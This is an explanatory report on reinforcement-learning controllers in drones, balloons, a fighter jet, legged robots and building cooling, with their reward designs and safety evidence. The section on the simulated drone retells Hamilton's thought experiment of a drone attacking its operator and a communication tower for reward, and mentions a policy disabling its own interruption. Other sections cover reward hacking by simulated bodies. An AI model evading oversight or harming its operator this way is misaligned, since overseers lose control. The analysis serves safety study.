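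Castro and Barbour listed the software as in full-time use in July 2025, which is the latest clear confirmation that the system is running. The 2026 summaries don't give its current status. Castro and Barbour also write that the AI is "now learning from real-world scenarios", but the Vanderbilt papers describe a policy trained in a simulator and don't mention training on live traffic. If the speed-limit policy now updates itself on the road, a month of testing before each release no longer covers every version that drivers encounter.

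## Drones and other aircraft

A racing drone needs new commands many times a second, whereas the controller on Interstate 24 makes a choice every 30 seconds, which gives other software time to check each one. One bad manoeuvre by a drone can end in a crash before anyone reacts. Researchers have also used learned controllers to steer balloons in the stratosphere and to fly a fighter jet with pilots on board.

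### Swift, the first champion-level racing drone

In first-person-view racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from their drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates. In 2022, Swift, a drone with four propellers, flew itself in races against three human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) explains how it worked.

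Swift's policy receives estimates of the drone's motion and position instead of raw camera images. A program computes these estimates from the images and from an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The estimates drift at high speed because the images blur, so a neural network also finds the corners of the gates, and the software corrects the estimated position by comparing the corners with a map of the course.

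The policy then receives 31 numbers. Fifteen give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four repeat the policy's last command. The policy outputs total thrust and a rotation rate for each of three axes, the same commands that human pilots give. A conventional feedback controller converts these into motor commands.

In training, the reward at each step was

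reward = (progress) + (camera view) + (smoothness) − (crash)

- Progress is the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate since the previous step.
- Camera view is highest when the camera points at the next gate, because a clear view of the gate improves the position estimate.
- Smoothness is a penalty for fast rotation and for abrupt changes in the commands.
- Crash is 5 points for hitting a gate or the ground, and it ends the run.

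A drone earns the same number of points for ten metres of progress whether it takes one second or two. A faster drone still earns more in total because each run lasts at most 1,500 steps, and it covers more distance in that time.

Training used 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes on one workstation. The team then flew the real drone around the course for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. They used this flight to learn how far off the onboard position estimates were and how the drone's real accelerations differed from the simulated ones. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

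The correction made a large difference in simulated tests. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with two other learned policies and with a controller that followed a precomputed path. All four completed the course with perfect position data and simplified physics. When the researchers added realistic errors, only Swift finished a lap. The comparison was uneven because the others had not used the real flight data. However, Swift was still the only one to finish reliably after the researchers gave the others the same model of position errors.

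Swift won 15 of its 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate and only two from being slower. It lost about a third of all its races to crashes.

Some of those crashes may be due to the reward Swift was trained with. Human pilots can slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time.

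### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and the races of 2026

Swift raced with only onboard sensors, but its developers had needed motion capture to correct the simulator. The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned outside positioning aids at every stage and gave the AI teams a standard drone with one camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won with the system described in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) dates the race to November 2025, but the team gives 11 and 12 April.

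MonoRace's policy sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second, without the conventional controller that Swift used between its policy and the motors. A race was two laps of a course with 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide.

| Knockout round | Delft drone | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | No finishing time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | No finishing time |
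| Final | No finishing time | No finishing time |

The other finalist had won a semi-final in 20.74 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster when it finished. But the drone won the title in a heat that neither side completed.

The team trained six networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The slowest completed 38 of 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. The network that won the separate time trial completed five of seven. In training, the team varied several of the simulated drone's properties by 50 per cent for the slowest network but by only 15 to 20 per cent for the fastest. They also trained the fastest with larger gates, which would teach it to leave less room for error on the real course.

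The simulator predicted finishing times well but crashes poorly. All six networks completed about 90 per cent of their simulated flights, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in position estimates that caused some of the real crashes. A team that chose a network from those results would not have known how often it would crash in real flights.

At the second championship, in January 2026, a human, Minchan Kim, beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four. According to the organiser, A2RL, the drone hit a gate in the deciding heat and could not recover. The same team had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds. In a race between four autonomous drones, two clipped gates almost immediately and a third spun off course, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*.

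Swift could not take opponents into account, but researchers have since trained policies to race against them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best learned lap took 5.10 seconds and a champion-level pilot's best took 5.19. The autonomous drone got its position from 42 motion-capture cameras around the arena. In an earlier comparison without such equipment, *On Your Own* (2025), the human was faster, at 5.04 seconds to the autonomous drone's 5.60.

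The organisers of the AI Grand Prix, a contest founded by the defence company Anduril, removed another advantage by not telling teams exactly where the gates would be. The contest compares flight software of all kinds, not only RL. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, reports that at the Californian semi-final one team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team reached the final with a drone that searched for each gate in turn and flew through it cautiously. Even so, the organisers promised indoor flight with consistent lighting, according to AI Grand Prix.

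### What a racing reward leaves out

Swift's reward does not account for harm to people. In an invented example, each metre of progress earns one point, and cutting a corner gains ten extra metres but sometimes causes a crash, which loses 5 points plus the points for the 200 metres left in the run. Cutting the corner then raises the average score as long as the chance of a crash is below 4.7 per cent. A race team might accept that risk, but the threshold would be the same if spectators were standing behind the gate.

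The MonoRace drone weighs 966 grams and reached 28.2 metres per second. At that speed it has about 385 joules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had fallen 40 metres without air resistance. Kaufmann and colleagues put the average reaction time of expert pilots at 220 milliseconds. In that time the drone would travel more than six metres, so a supervisor beside the track could hardly prevent a collision with someone nearby.

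The reward also includes no incentive for staying well clear of obstacles. Passing a few centimetres from the edge of a gate earns about the same reward as passing through the middle, and may be faster. Designers can enlarge the margin by training with smaller gates, but they have to decide how much speed to give up.

Battery and motor wear matter little in a race that lasts 20 seconds. Swift's simulator models the battery because the motors turn more slowly as the voltage falls, but the reward does not penalize energy use. Four of MonoRace's six networks had no penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands. A delivery company would want to penalize both energy use and abrupt changes, since it pays for the batteries and a worn motor can fail in flight.

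Swift's training runs ended at the first crash, so the policy was not trained to fly a damaged drone or land one safely. Human pilots can hit a gate at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. Engineers can train recovery as a separate skill. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that gets a fallen drone off the ground and back to a stable hover by running its propellers in reverse. A drone over a crowd would also need to choose where to land, and racing rewards don't cover that choice.

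Successful races are weak evidence that a drone is safe to fly over people, partly because they involve so few flights. After Delft's engineers fixed a sensor problem, their time-trial network completed all three of its flights, but a drone that succeeds only 37 per cent of the time would complete three in a row about once in 20 attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone crashes less than once in 100,000 flights, a team would need about 300,000 flights without a crash.

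A street also differs from a racecourse in ways that more flights on the same course would not address. MonoRace works out its position from rectangular gates of known size and location. Without them, it would lose the measurements that correct its position estimate, and the policy would soon be responding to a false location. MonoRace also can't detect other drones, and in a four-drone race in 2025 it flew into one it was about to lap.

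### When light, wind, payload or hardware change

Changes in lighting mainly affect the position estimate. Swift's gate detector relies on the course looking as it did in training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the course looks different. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team that lost the 2026 final, told Khaleej Times that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that disturbance from a nearby drone can make her team's drone lose control. Neither account gives a failure rate.

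The Delft team measured what happened when sensors failed. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer beyond its limit of 16 times gravity, after which its readings could be badly wrong. This caused the time-trial network to crash in two of its first four flights. The engineers then had the software switch to predicted accelerations whenever the measured ones looked implausible.

Electrical interference also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted. With 75 per cent corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next. The policy was probably responding appropriately to the position it received, so retraining it alone would not have prevented these crashes.

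Learned controllers have coped well with moderate wind and extra weight. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a policy meant to fly many kinds of quadrotor. The policy flew outdoors in gusts of up to 10 metres per second and could follow a set path with a 600-gram water bottle attached to the drone. It also flew a drone with four different propellers, although every drone in training had four identical ones. When the researchers hit a hovering drone hard from below, it tipped past 90 degrees and lost height before recovering. Recovering is a good result in an open field, but the lost height could matter if the drone were just above a crowd.

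*Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) tested a policy in simulated winds of 13 to 15 metres per second, after training it at 3 to 12. Its average distance from the intended path was 1.30 metres, compared with 5.19 for a simple feedback controller. Much of this apparent advantage arose because the feedback controller broke down in strong wind. In the policy's worst run, the distance was 3.8 metres, which would be harmless over a field but could put a drone into a wall on a narrow street.

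Whether a learned controller looks better than a conventional one can depend on which conventional controller it is compared with. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026), a conventional controller with settings from a 27-gram drone crashed in every windy test on a racing drone about 30 times as heavy. Another conventional controller, tuned once for the racing drone, never crashed. Learned controllers did better than the badly tuned one, but that does not show that RL is better for flying in wind.

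Damage reduces the margin for error even when the drone can still fly. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) simulated worn motors by changing the strength of the four thrusters to between 80 and 110 per cent of normal. The learned controller could still recover from pushes, but only much weaker ones than with healthy motors. Model predictive control failed in almost every test, but its model still assumed healthy motors. A version that estimated the damage would probably do much better.

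### Stratospheric balloons

Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they stayed near a ground station by moving up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Marc Bellemare, Salvatore Candido and colleagues described a learned controller for this task in a 2020 paper in Nature, *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*.

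Every three minutes, the policy chose whether to go up, go down or stay at the same height. The reward depended mainly on the distance d from the station in kilometres:

reward = 1 if d ≤ 50, otherwise 0.4 × 2^(−(d − 50) ÷ 100)

The reward drops to 0.4 just outside the 50-kilometre circle and declines to 0.2 at 150 kilometres. The sudden drop strongly favours staying inside, while the slow decline beyond it still rewards a balloon for drifting back. The designers also reduced the reward slightly when the balloon used scarce energy to change height.

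The proxy is close to what Loon wanted, because a balloon inside the circle could serve its customers. The policy earns no more reward at one kilometre from the station than at 49, so it gains nothing by taking risks for extra precision. The formula does not cover other aircraft or where a balloon comes down, which Loon's staff handled separately.

The researchers trained the policy on historical wind records with random variations added, then tested it against Loon's hand-designed controller over the Pacific for 39 days. The learned controller kept balloons within range 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the older one. This is stronger evidence than most drone races provide, because the test lasted weeks and compared the policy with a controller Loon already relied on.

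A balloon in a wind of 10 metres per second drifts 1.8 kilometres between decisions, a small part of a 50-kilometre radius. One poor decision therefore does little harm, and an operator has time to notice a series of them. Some problems are more urgent, such as overpressure in the balloon or a flat battery before sunrise. The Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google researchers later released, includes fixed safety layers that override the policy when height, pressure or stored energy approaches a limit.

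### A fighter jet with safety pilots

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and take commands from experimental software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it to test machine-learning pilots for close-range air combat.

The project began in simulators, where in August 2020 a program that Heron Systems had trained with RL beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, and the contest rewarded its great skill at firing during head-on passes, which training rules forbid in real aircraft because of the risk of collision. Shield AI bought Heron the following year and became one of several suppliers of software for the X-62A.

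The first flights under AI control took place in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA's programme manager said the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulations but there were no major problems. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacking ones, and finally flew the two aircraft head-on at each other. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to close that distance in just over a second.

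Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch off the AI. The X-62A's systems can also return control to the pilot when the aircraft nears a preset limit. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights. It did not say which side had won or publish the rewards used in training.

The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of one finished controller. They show that learned pilots could fly within the training rules under close supervision, but provide little evidence about how such pilots would behave with no human on board or against an opponent who broke the rules.

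### The simulated drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone trained to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had the final say over each attack. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. After the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

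The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published the story in its summary, and news outlets around the world repeated it as the result of a real simulation. No such simulation had taken place. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

The reasoning behind the story still holds for some rewards. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it attacks, and its operator forbids three. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that total to 50, which makes obeying the better option. But destroying the tower still earns 100, because the designers have not penalised it.

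Destroying the tower helps the drone earn more reward only if it can attack without permission once the operator has gone silent. If its weapons need approval for every target, destroying the tower stops all further attacks and earns no reward. Training would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could target. Equivalent conditions existed in Leike and colleagues' simulated warehouse, where the best policy disabled its own interruption. Hamilton's story is a useful warning about rewards and permission systems, but it is not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way.

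### Which drones in service use reinforcement learning?

Most drones do not need RL to stay in the air. Widely used autopilots such as PX4 and ArduPilot normally stabilise a drone with feedback control and follow a route set by a person or planning program. An "AI drone" may use neural networks only to interpret camera images. The table separates known uses of RL from uses that public descriptions don't confirm.

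| Aircraft | What is publicly known | RL in flight control? |
|---|---|---|
| Wing and Zipline delivery drones | Automated routes and onboard sensing | Not established |
| Skydio inspection drones | Neural networks for vision, with a motion planner | Not established |
| Attack drones with target lock | Software follows a target in the camera image | Not established; tracking does not require it |
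| Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone | The company has used RL in air-combat software | Not established for this aircraft |
| Loon balloons | A learned policy chose when to change height | Yes, for navigation; Alphabet announced Loon's closure in 2021 |

Loon described its controller as the first use of RL in a production aerospace system. The policy decided where the balloon should go, and conventional equipment operated the pump and valves. RL had much more direct control of the racing drones, but only in races and experiments.

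The table is least reliable for armed drones, because companies and armed forces rarely publish their control software. An undisclosed system could already be in use. Interest in moving racing technology into defence is clear. Bahnam and colleagues mention military uses of their work, though they hope civilian uses will dominate, and Brejlová reports that Anduril uses its contest to recruit engineers.

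## Walking and humanoid robots

Many walking robots, like racing drones, learn in a simulator before they run on real hardware. Two-legged robots also carry a risk that cars and traffic signals don't. They need a working controller to stay upright, so a robot that is switched off can fall and hurt someone.

### Four thousand robots at once

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot in parallel on one graphics processor. In under 20 minutes, the copies took about 147 million actions in total, equal to 34 days of walking at 50 actions a second. An earlier learned controller for rough ground had taken 120 hours to train.

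The policy receives the robot's speed and tilt, the position and speed of each joint, its own last action, the target walking speed, and 108 height measurements of the nearby ground. It outputs a target position for every joint, and a conventional feedback controller turns those targets into motor torques.

Each simulated robot started on easy ground. If it crossed its 8-metre square, it moved to a harder one, with step heights rising from 5 to 20 centimetres. If it covered less than half the distance it should have, it moved back. The researchers also varied the ground friction between robots, added errors to the sensor readings and pushed every robot every 10 seconds.

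Developers train humanoid robots in much the same way. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and it raised the minimum delay before a command takes effect from two time steps to five during training. The policies then ran on the real humanoid with no further training.

Training has since become faster. *nanoG1*, an open-source project, trains a simulated Unitree G1, a 29-joint humanoid, to walk in 58.9 seconds. Its first successful version took 6.1 hours. At this speed, a developer can try dozens of reward functions in a day, and much of the remaining skill is in writing them.

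### What a walking reward contains

The table combines terms from Rudin and colleagues' reward and the humanoid rewards in *SOLO* (2026) and *CoRe-MoE* (2026). Each reward has its own scale, so the weights are comparable only within a source.

| Term | Quantity at each step | Weight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | e^(−(speed error)² ÷ 0.25) | +1 | Rudin and colleagues |
| Joint torque | Sum of the squared torques | −0.00002 | Rudin and colleagues |
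| Foot contact | Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 seconds | +2 | Rudin and colleagues |
| Energy | Size of (torque × joint speed) over all joints | −0.001 | SOLO |
| Staying up | 1 for every step before a fall | +3 | CoRe-MoE |

The speed term equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and falls towards zero as the error grows. Rudin and colleagues added the foot-contact term to reward long steps because long steps look better.

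Their reward has no separate penalty for falling. Instead, the run ends when the robot's body touches the ground, and the robot loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. This discourages falling only if the bonuses in the remaining steps would outweigh the penalties. Otherwise, the best policy is to fall over at once. A bonus for staying up, as in CoRe-MoE, prevents that.

A change to one weight can stop a robot from walking. Suppose each of a robot's 12 motors produces 40 newton-metres of torque when walking and 20 when standing. These torques are invented, but the formulas and the first weight come from Rudin and colleagues.

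| Commanded speed | Torque weight | Score for walking | Score for standing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.00002 | 0.62 | −0.08 | Walk |
| 1 m/s | 0.0001 | −0.92 | −0.46 | Stand |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.00002 | 0.62 | 0.76 | Stand |

In the second row, a torque penalty five times as heavy makes standing still the better choice. In the third row the weight is back to normal, but the command is so slow that a stationary robot already earns most of the speed reward. (The row assumes that slow walking takes as much torque as fast walking.)

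In CoRe-MoE, a robot can earn up to 7 points at each step for staying up, turning as told and moving at the right speed. A robot told to walk straight ahead can earn 5 of those points by standing still, so a term named "Don't wait" subtracts half a point whenever the robot hardly moves after an order to walk.

Rudin and colleagues also had to adjust their reward weights after watching the results. The policy always learned to trot, but the robot often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low. For the much lighter Unitree A1, they reduced the torque penalty. Cassie, a two-legged robot, learned to walk only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. The teams that wrote driving rewards also adjusted them after watching the results.

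None of the reward terms listed here concerns people. Rudin and colleagues penalise contact between the robot's shins or knees and its surroundings, but the penalty for one continuous contact is only a thousandth of the reward for walking at the right speed. The simulator contained stairs and obstacles but no people, so the policy was not trained to treat a child's leg differently from a step.

### Simulated bodies that found loopholes

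The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged figure used as a standard test for RL algorithms. It can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. Its reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. A fall doesn't end the run, and the reward doesn't depend on which way up the body is.

In his 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Google researcher Alex Irpan described a half-cheetah that learned to run on its back. He guessed that falling forwards scored better than standing still early in training, and that a hard push from there flipped the body over for a little more reward. By then, learning to move upside down was easier than learning to get up. Running upright would have scored higher, so this was partly a failure of training, but the reward also allowed running upside down. Rudin and colleagues' rule that a run ends when the body touches the ground would have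 prevented it.

Other simulated bodies have exploited errors in the physics. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune, Dusan Misevic and colleagues collected such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The programs used simulated evolution instead of RL, but they also kept whatever scored highest. One simulator became inaccurate when body parts moved very fast, and swimming creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Creatures selected for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which set off a collision error that threw them into the air.

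The same collection includes loopholes that did not depend on physics errors. Creatures selected for speed grew tall and moved by falling over. In another experiment, researchers searched for the best way for a six-legged robot to walk at each level of foot contact. They expected to find nothing for zero contact, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

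A real motor can't draw energy from a rounding error, so a policy that depends on one will fail when it leaves the simulator, and an engineer will probably notice. A gap in the reward, however, remains on real hardware, because a real tall machine can still fall over and a real six-legged robot can still walk on its elbows.

### When the policy reaches real motors

Twitching is also a problem on a real robot because rapid changes in command heat the motors and wear the gears. Rudin and colleagues' reward therefore penalises changes in joint targets from one time step to the next, and SOLO has a similar term.

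The simulated motors must also respond roughly as the real ones do. ANYmal's motors drive its joints through springs, an arrangement that is hard to describe with equations, so Rudin and colleagues used a neural network to predict the torque each command would produce. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) skips this step and varies the joint properties by up to 50 per cent in training, so that the real values should lie within that range. This takes less work, but the policy has to handle many joint properties that the real robot doesn't have.

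*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a way to narrow the gap between simulation and hardware. The researchers recorded data from Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, compared its distribution with that of simulated data, and searched for the simulator settings that brought the two closest together. The resulting policy ran at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of the standard controller, so the robot would hit an obstacle with more than nine times the energy.

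Rudin and colleagues sent the policy's commands to the joints of a real ANYmal robot without filtering them or checking them against limits. The robot climbed stairs, but its laser-scanner map of the ground was much less accurate than the simulator's, and the robot became less reliable at high speed. The researchers capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second.

### Falls and faults at work

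Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company added RL to the controller of its commercial robot Spot in software version 4.0, which reached customers in 2024. The previous controller computed dozens of possible plans in under a millisecond, each with model predictive control, and picked the one with the best score. In the new version, a learned policy handles the part of the decision that engineers found hard to program, and a model-based controller handles the rest.

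The company first tested the policy in hundreds of simulated scenarios, then on an in-house fleet that runs for more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs and various floors and in simulated weather. When a robot falls, engineers try to reproduce the fall in the simulator and add it to the training or test set. This process can fix only falls the simulator can reproduce.

With its previous controller, Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls. Boston Dynamics reports that the robot is now less likely to fall but gives no new figure, though it should have one. If a robot falls every 300 hours, a fleet running 2,000 hours a week will have six or seven falls a week, and the company would be able to detect a halving of the rate within a month or two. Fall data on this scale is far better evidence than a handful of drone races can provide, and customers could use it if the company published it.

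There is less evidence for humanoids. Figure, a Californian manufacturer, announced in March 2025 that it had used RL to train a walking controller for its Figure 02 robot. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers that model's 11 months at a factory in South Carolina, where it loaded sheet-metal parts for welding, but doesn't identify the controller used for walking. BMW Group says the work lasted ten months, and it plans to use the next model, Figure 03, in logistics.

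Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. The forearm, where the wiring and electronics were tightly packed, was the most common point of hardware failure. Figure gives its targets for accuracy (over 99 per cent of loading cycles in a shift) and human interventions (none), but not the results or the number of falls.

The job also involved little walking. Figure estimates that the robot took 1.2 million steps over more than 200 miles, or about 16 steps a minute of about 27 centimetres each. Even if it never fell, 1,250 hours would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it falls less than once in about 420 hours. Spot's older controller had already reached that range, and Figure's robot was walking on easier ground.

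### Cutting the power makes it fall

An emergency stop on a factory arm can cut power to the motors while brakes hold the arm in place, but a robot balancing on two legs has no equivalent. In simulations reported in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a G1 humanoid that received no commands collapsed to the ground.

If a 60-kilogram robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a stiff pole from a lean of five degrees, it hits the floor in about 1.2 seconds. Its head is then moving at 7 metres per second, and the fall has released about 500 joules, more than the racing drone's kinetic energy at top speed. A robot with limp joints would crumple and probably land closer to its feet, but the fall would release much the same energy.

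A walking robot is often off balance between steps, so locking its joints to stop it can make it topple. It is gentler to keep the power on and have the robot sit or crouch before switching off. That takes a second or more, during which the battery, motors, tilt sensor and controller must all work, even though a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A separate backup controller helps only if it can take over in mid-stride. A robot that is on a staircase or carrying a heavy box may be unable to reach a safe pose.

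Falling is less of a problem for four-legged robots, since they can stand on three legs and don't have far to drop. The dependable way to protect people from a falling humanoid is to keep them outside the area where it could land, which makes it harder to sell the robot as something that works alongside people.

### A lawsuit over impact forces

A humanoid can also injure people with its arms while standing. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company for wrongful termination in a California federal court on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He alleges that he was fired after warning executives that the robots could fracture a human skull. He also alleges that the F.02 model, in the company's impact tests, produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

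According to Futurism, the complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in its steel door. Robotics and Automation News cites Futurism but gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, which looks like a copying error.

Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to Notebookcheck. Gruendel's claims are one side's allegations, and the reports don't give the force in newtons, describe how the tests were done, or link the punch to a learned controller. A strong arm is dangerous whatever software moves it, so the motors or a guard that doesn't depend on the policy must limit its force.

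### Safety standards for robots that balance

Existing industrial standards don't cover balancing machines, according to a proposal for a new standard, which the British trade body MTA has circulated. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that must balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial settings.

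ISO, the international standards body, is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill the gap. It will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they move on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, which still needs a wider round of comment and voting before publication. A European project to adopt it began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

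The standard doesn't cover all the places where such robots already work. It leaves out hazards from extreme climates, underground use and nuclear environments, but Boston Dynamics lists nuclear plant decommissioning and work in frozen Arctic pit mines among Spot's jobs. It also won't cover humanoids in homes, because it is an industrial standard.

### When a language model gives the orders

In 2026, several teams used general-purpose AI models to control robots. Most of these systems have one part that interprets the scene and selects the next action, and another that controls the limbs. A limb controller described as "learned" or "pretrained" may come from RL or from imitating recorded movements.

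In a study Anthropic published in July, Berman and colleagues had AI models control the joints of a simulated G1 directly. No model could get the robot to stand up from the floor. Speed was one obstacle, because real-time joint control would take about 83 decisions a second and the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model decided. The models did much better when they sent speed and direction commands to a pretrained walking policy. They also trained walking policies with RL, using rewards they wrote themselves, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the best ones within four hours.

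Later systems have gone further.

- In *HITCH* (2026), a vision-language model directs a real G1. A planner turns its instructions into whole-body poses, and a learned tracker carries them out. The robot completed 13 of 20 carrying tasks and 6 of 10 navigation tasks.
- *ATLAS* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to plan tasks for a G1 after seeing one human video. A frozen tracker helps to move the body, while an external computer keeps updating another part of the controller, so tests done before installation cover only some of what runs on the robot.
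- At two Mercedes-Benz plants, one Google DeepMind model followed the overall workflow while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved the arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo 2. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the robot picked parts with 96 per cent success, and that the company did not disclose the number of trials.

In simulation, the newest models can now walk a humanoid robot to a goal, but they have much more trouble using its hands. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated G1. Every model reached its goal in every navigation test without disturbing the packages on the way. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, however, only five dishes ended up in the rack. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes.

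Hand skills are improving quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the same model completed 41.2 per cent of attempts across 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. That robot doesn't have to walk, so the gain is in how it uses its arms.

A model's poor decision can cause an accident even if the robot's legs work perfectly. When Berman and colleagues let models steer a real four-legged Unitree Go2, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a rubbish bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark at the centre of the image. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

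Training the walking policy further would not prevent either mistake. A speed-tracking reward trains a policy to walk at the commanded speed, so a better policy would have reached the glass sooner. A separate obstacle sensor that can halt the robot would help, if it detects glass and the robot can stop without falling.

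## Cooling systems, chemical plants and fusion devices

Learned controllers have run cooling systems, chemical plants and fusion devices. The first two mostly respond over minutes or hours, so an operator usually has time to correct a bad command before it does damage. In a fusion device, the magnets that hold the hot plasma in place need new commands thousands of times a second, which is too fast for anyone to step in.

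### Google's data centres

In a large cooling system, cold water circulates through the building and absorbs heat. Machines called chillers cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Engineers give each machine a set point, a target such as a water temperature, and a conventional feedback controller adjusts the valves and motors to reach it. Learned cooling controllers often choose only the set points.

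By August 2018, Google had put software in direct charge of the cooling at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict the energy use of different combinations of settings. The software drops combinations that would break a safety limit or whose effects are too uncertain, then sends the most efficient of the rest to the data centre, where the local control system checks the settings against its own limits. Operators can switch back to the ordinary control rules at any time.

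Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of around 30 per cent, up from 12 per cent at launch. This is a company figure measured against the sites' past performance, so it may include the effects of other changes.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's data-centre cooling system counts as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of its confirmed cases because it found no public primary source showing that Google used RL rather than predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres, and most of the researchers worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. Their algorithm predicts the results of many possible settings and picks the best, which resembles model predictive control. Its developers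 call it RL because it learns to make those predictions from its experience of running the plant.

### Two buildings on alternate days

Luo and colleagues tested their controller on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplied the buildings' control systems.

Every five minutes the controller received 50 numbers, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on. It chose 12 settings, including the water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run. The reward was minus the energy the chiller plant had used in those five minutes. The reward did not include comfort or equipment safety, so these depended entirely on the constraints.

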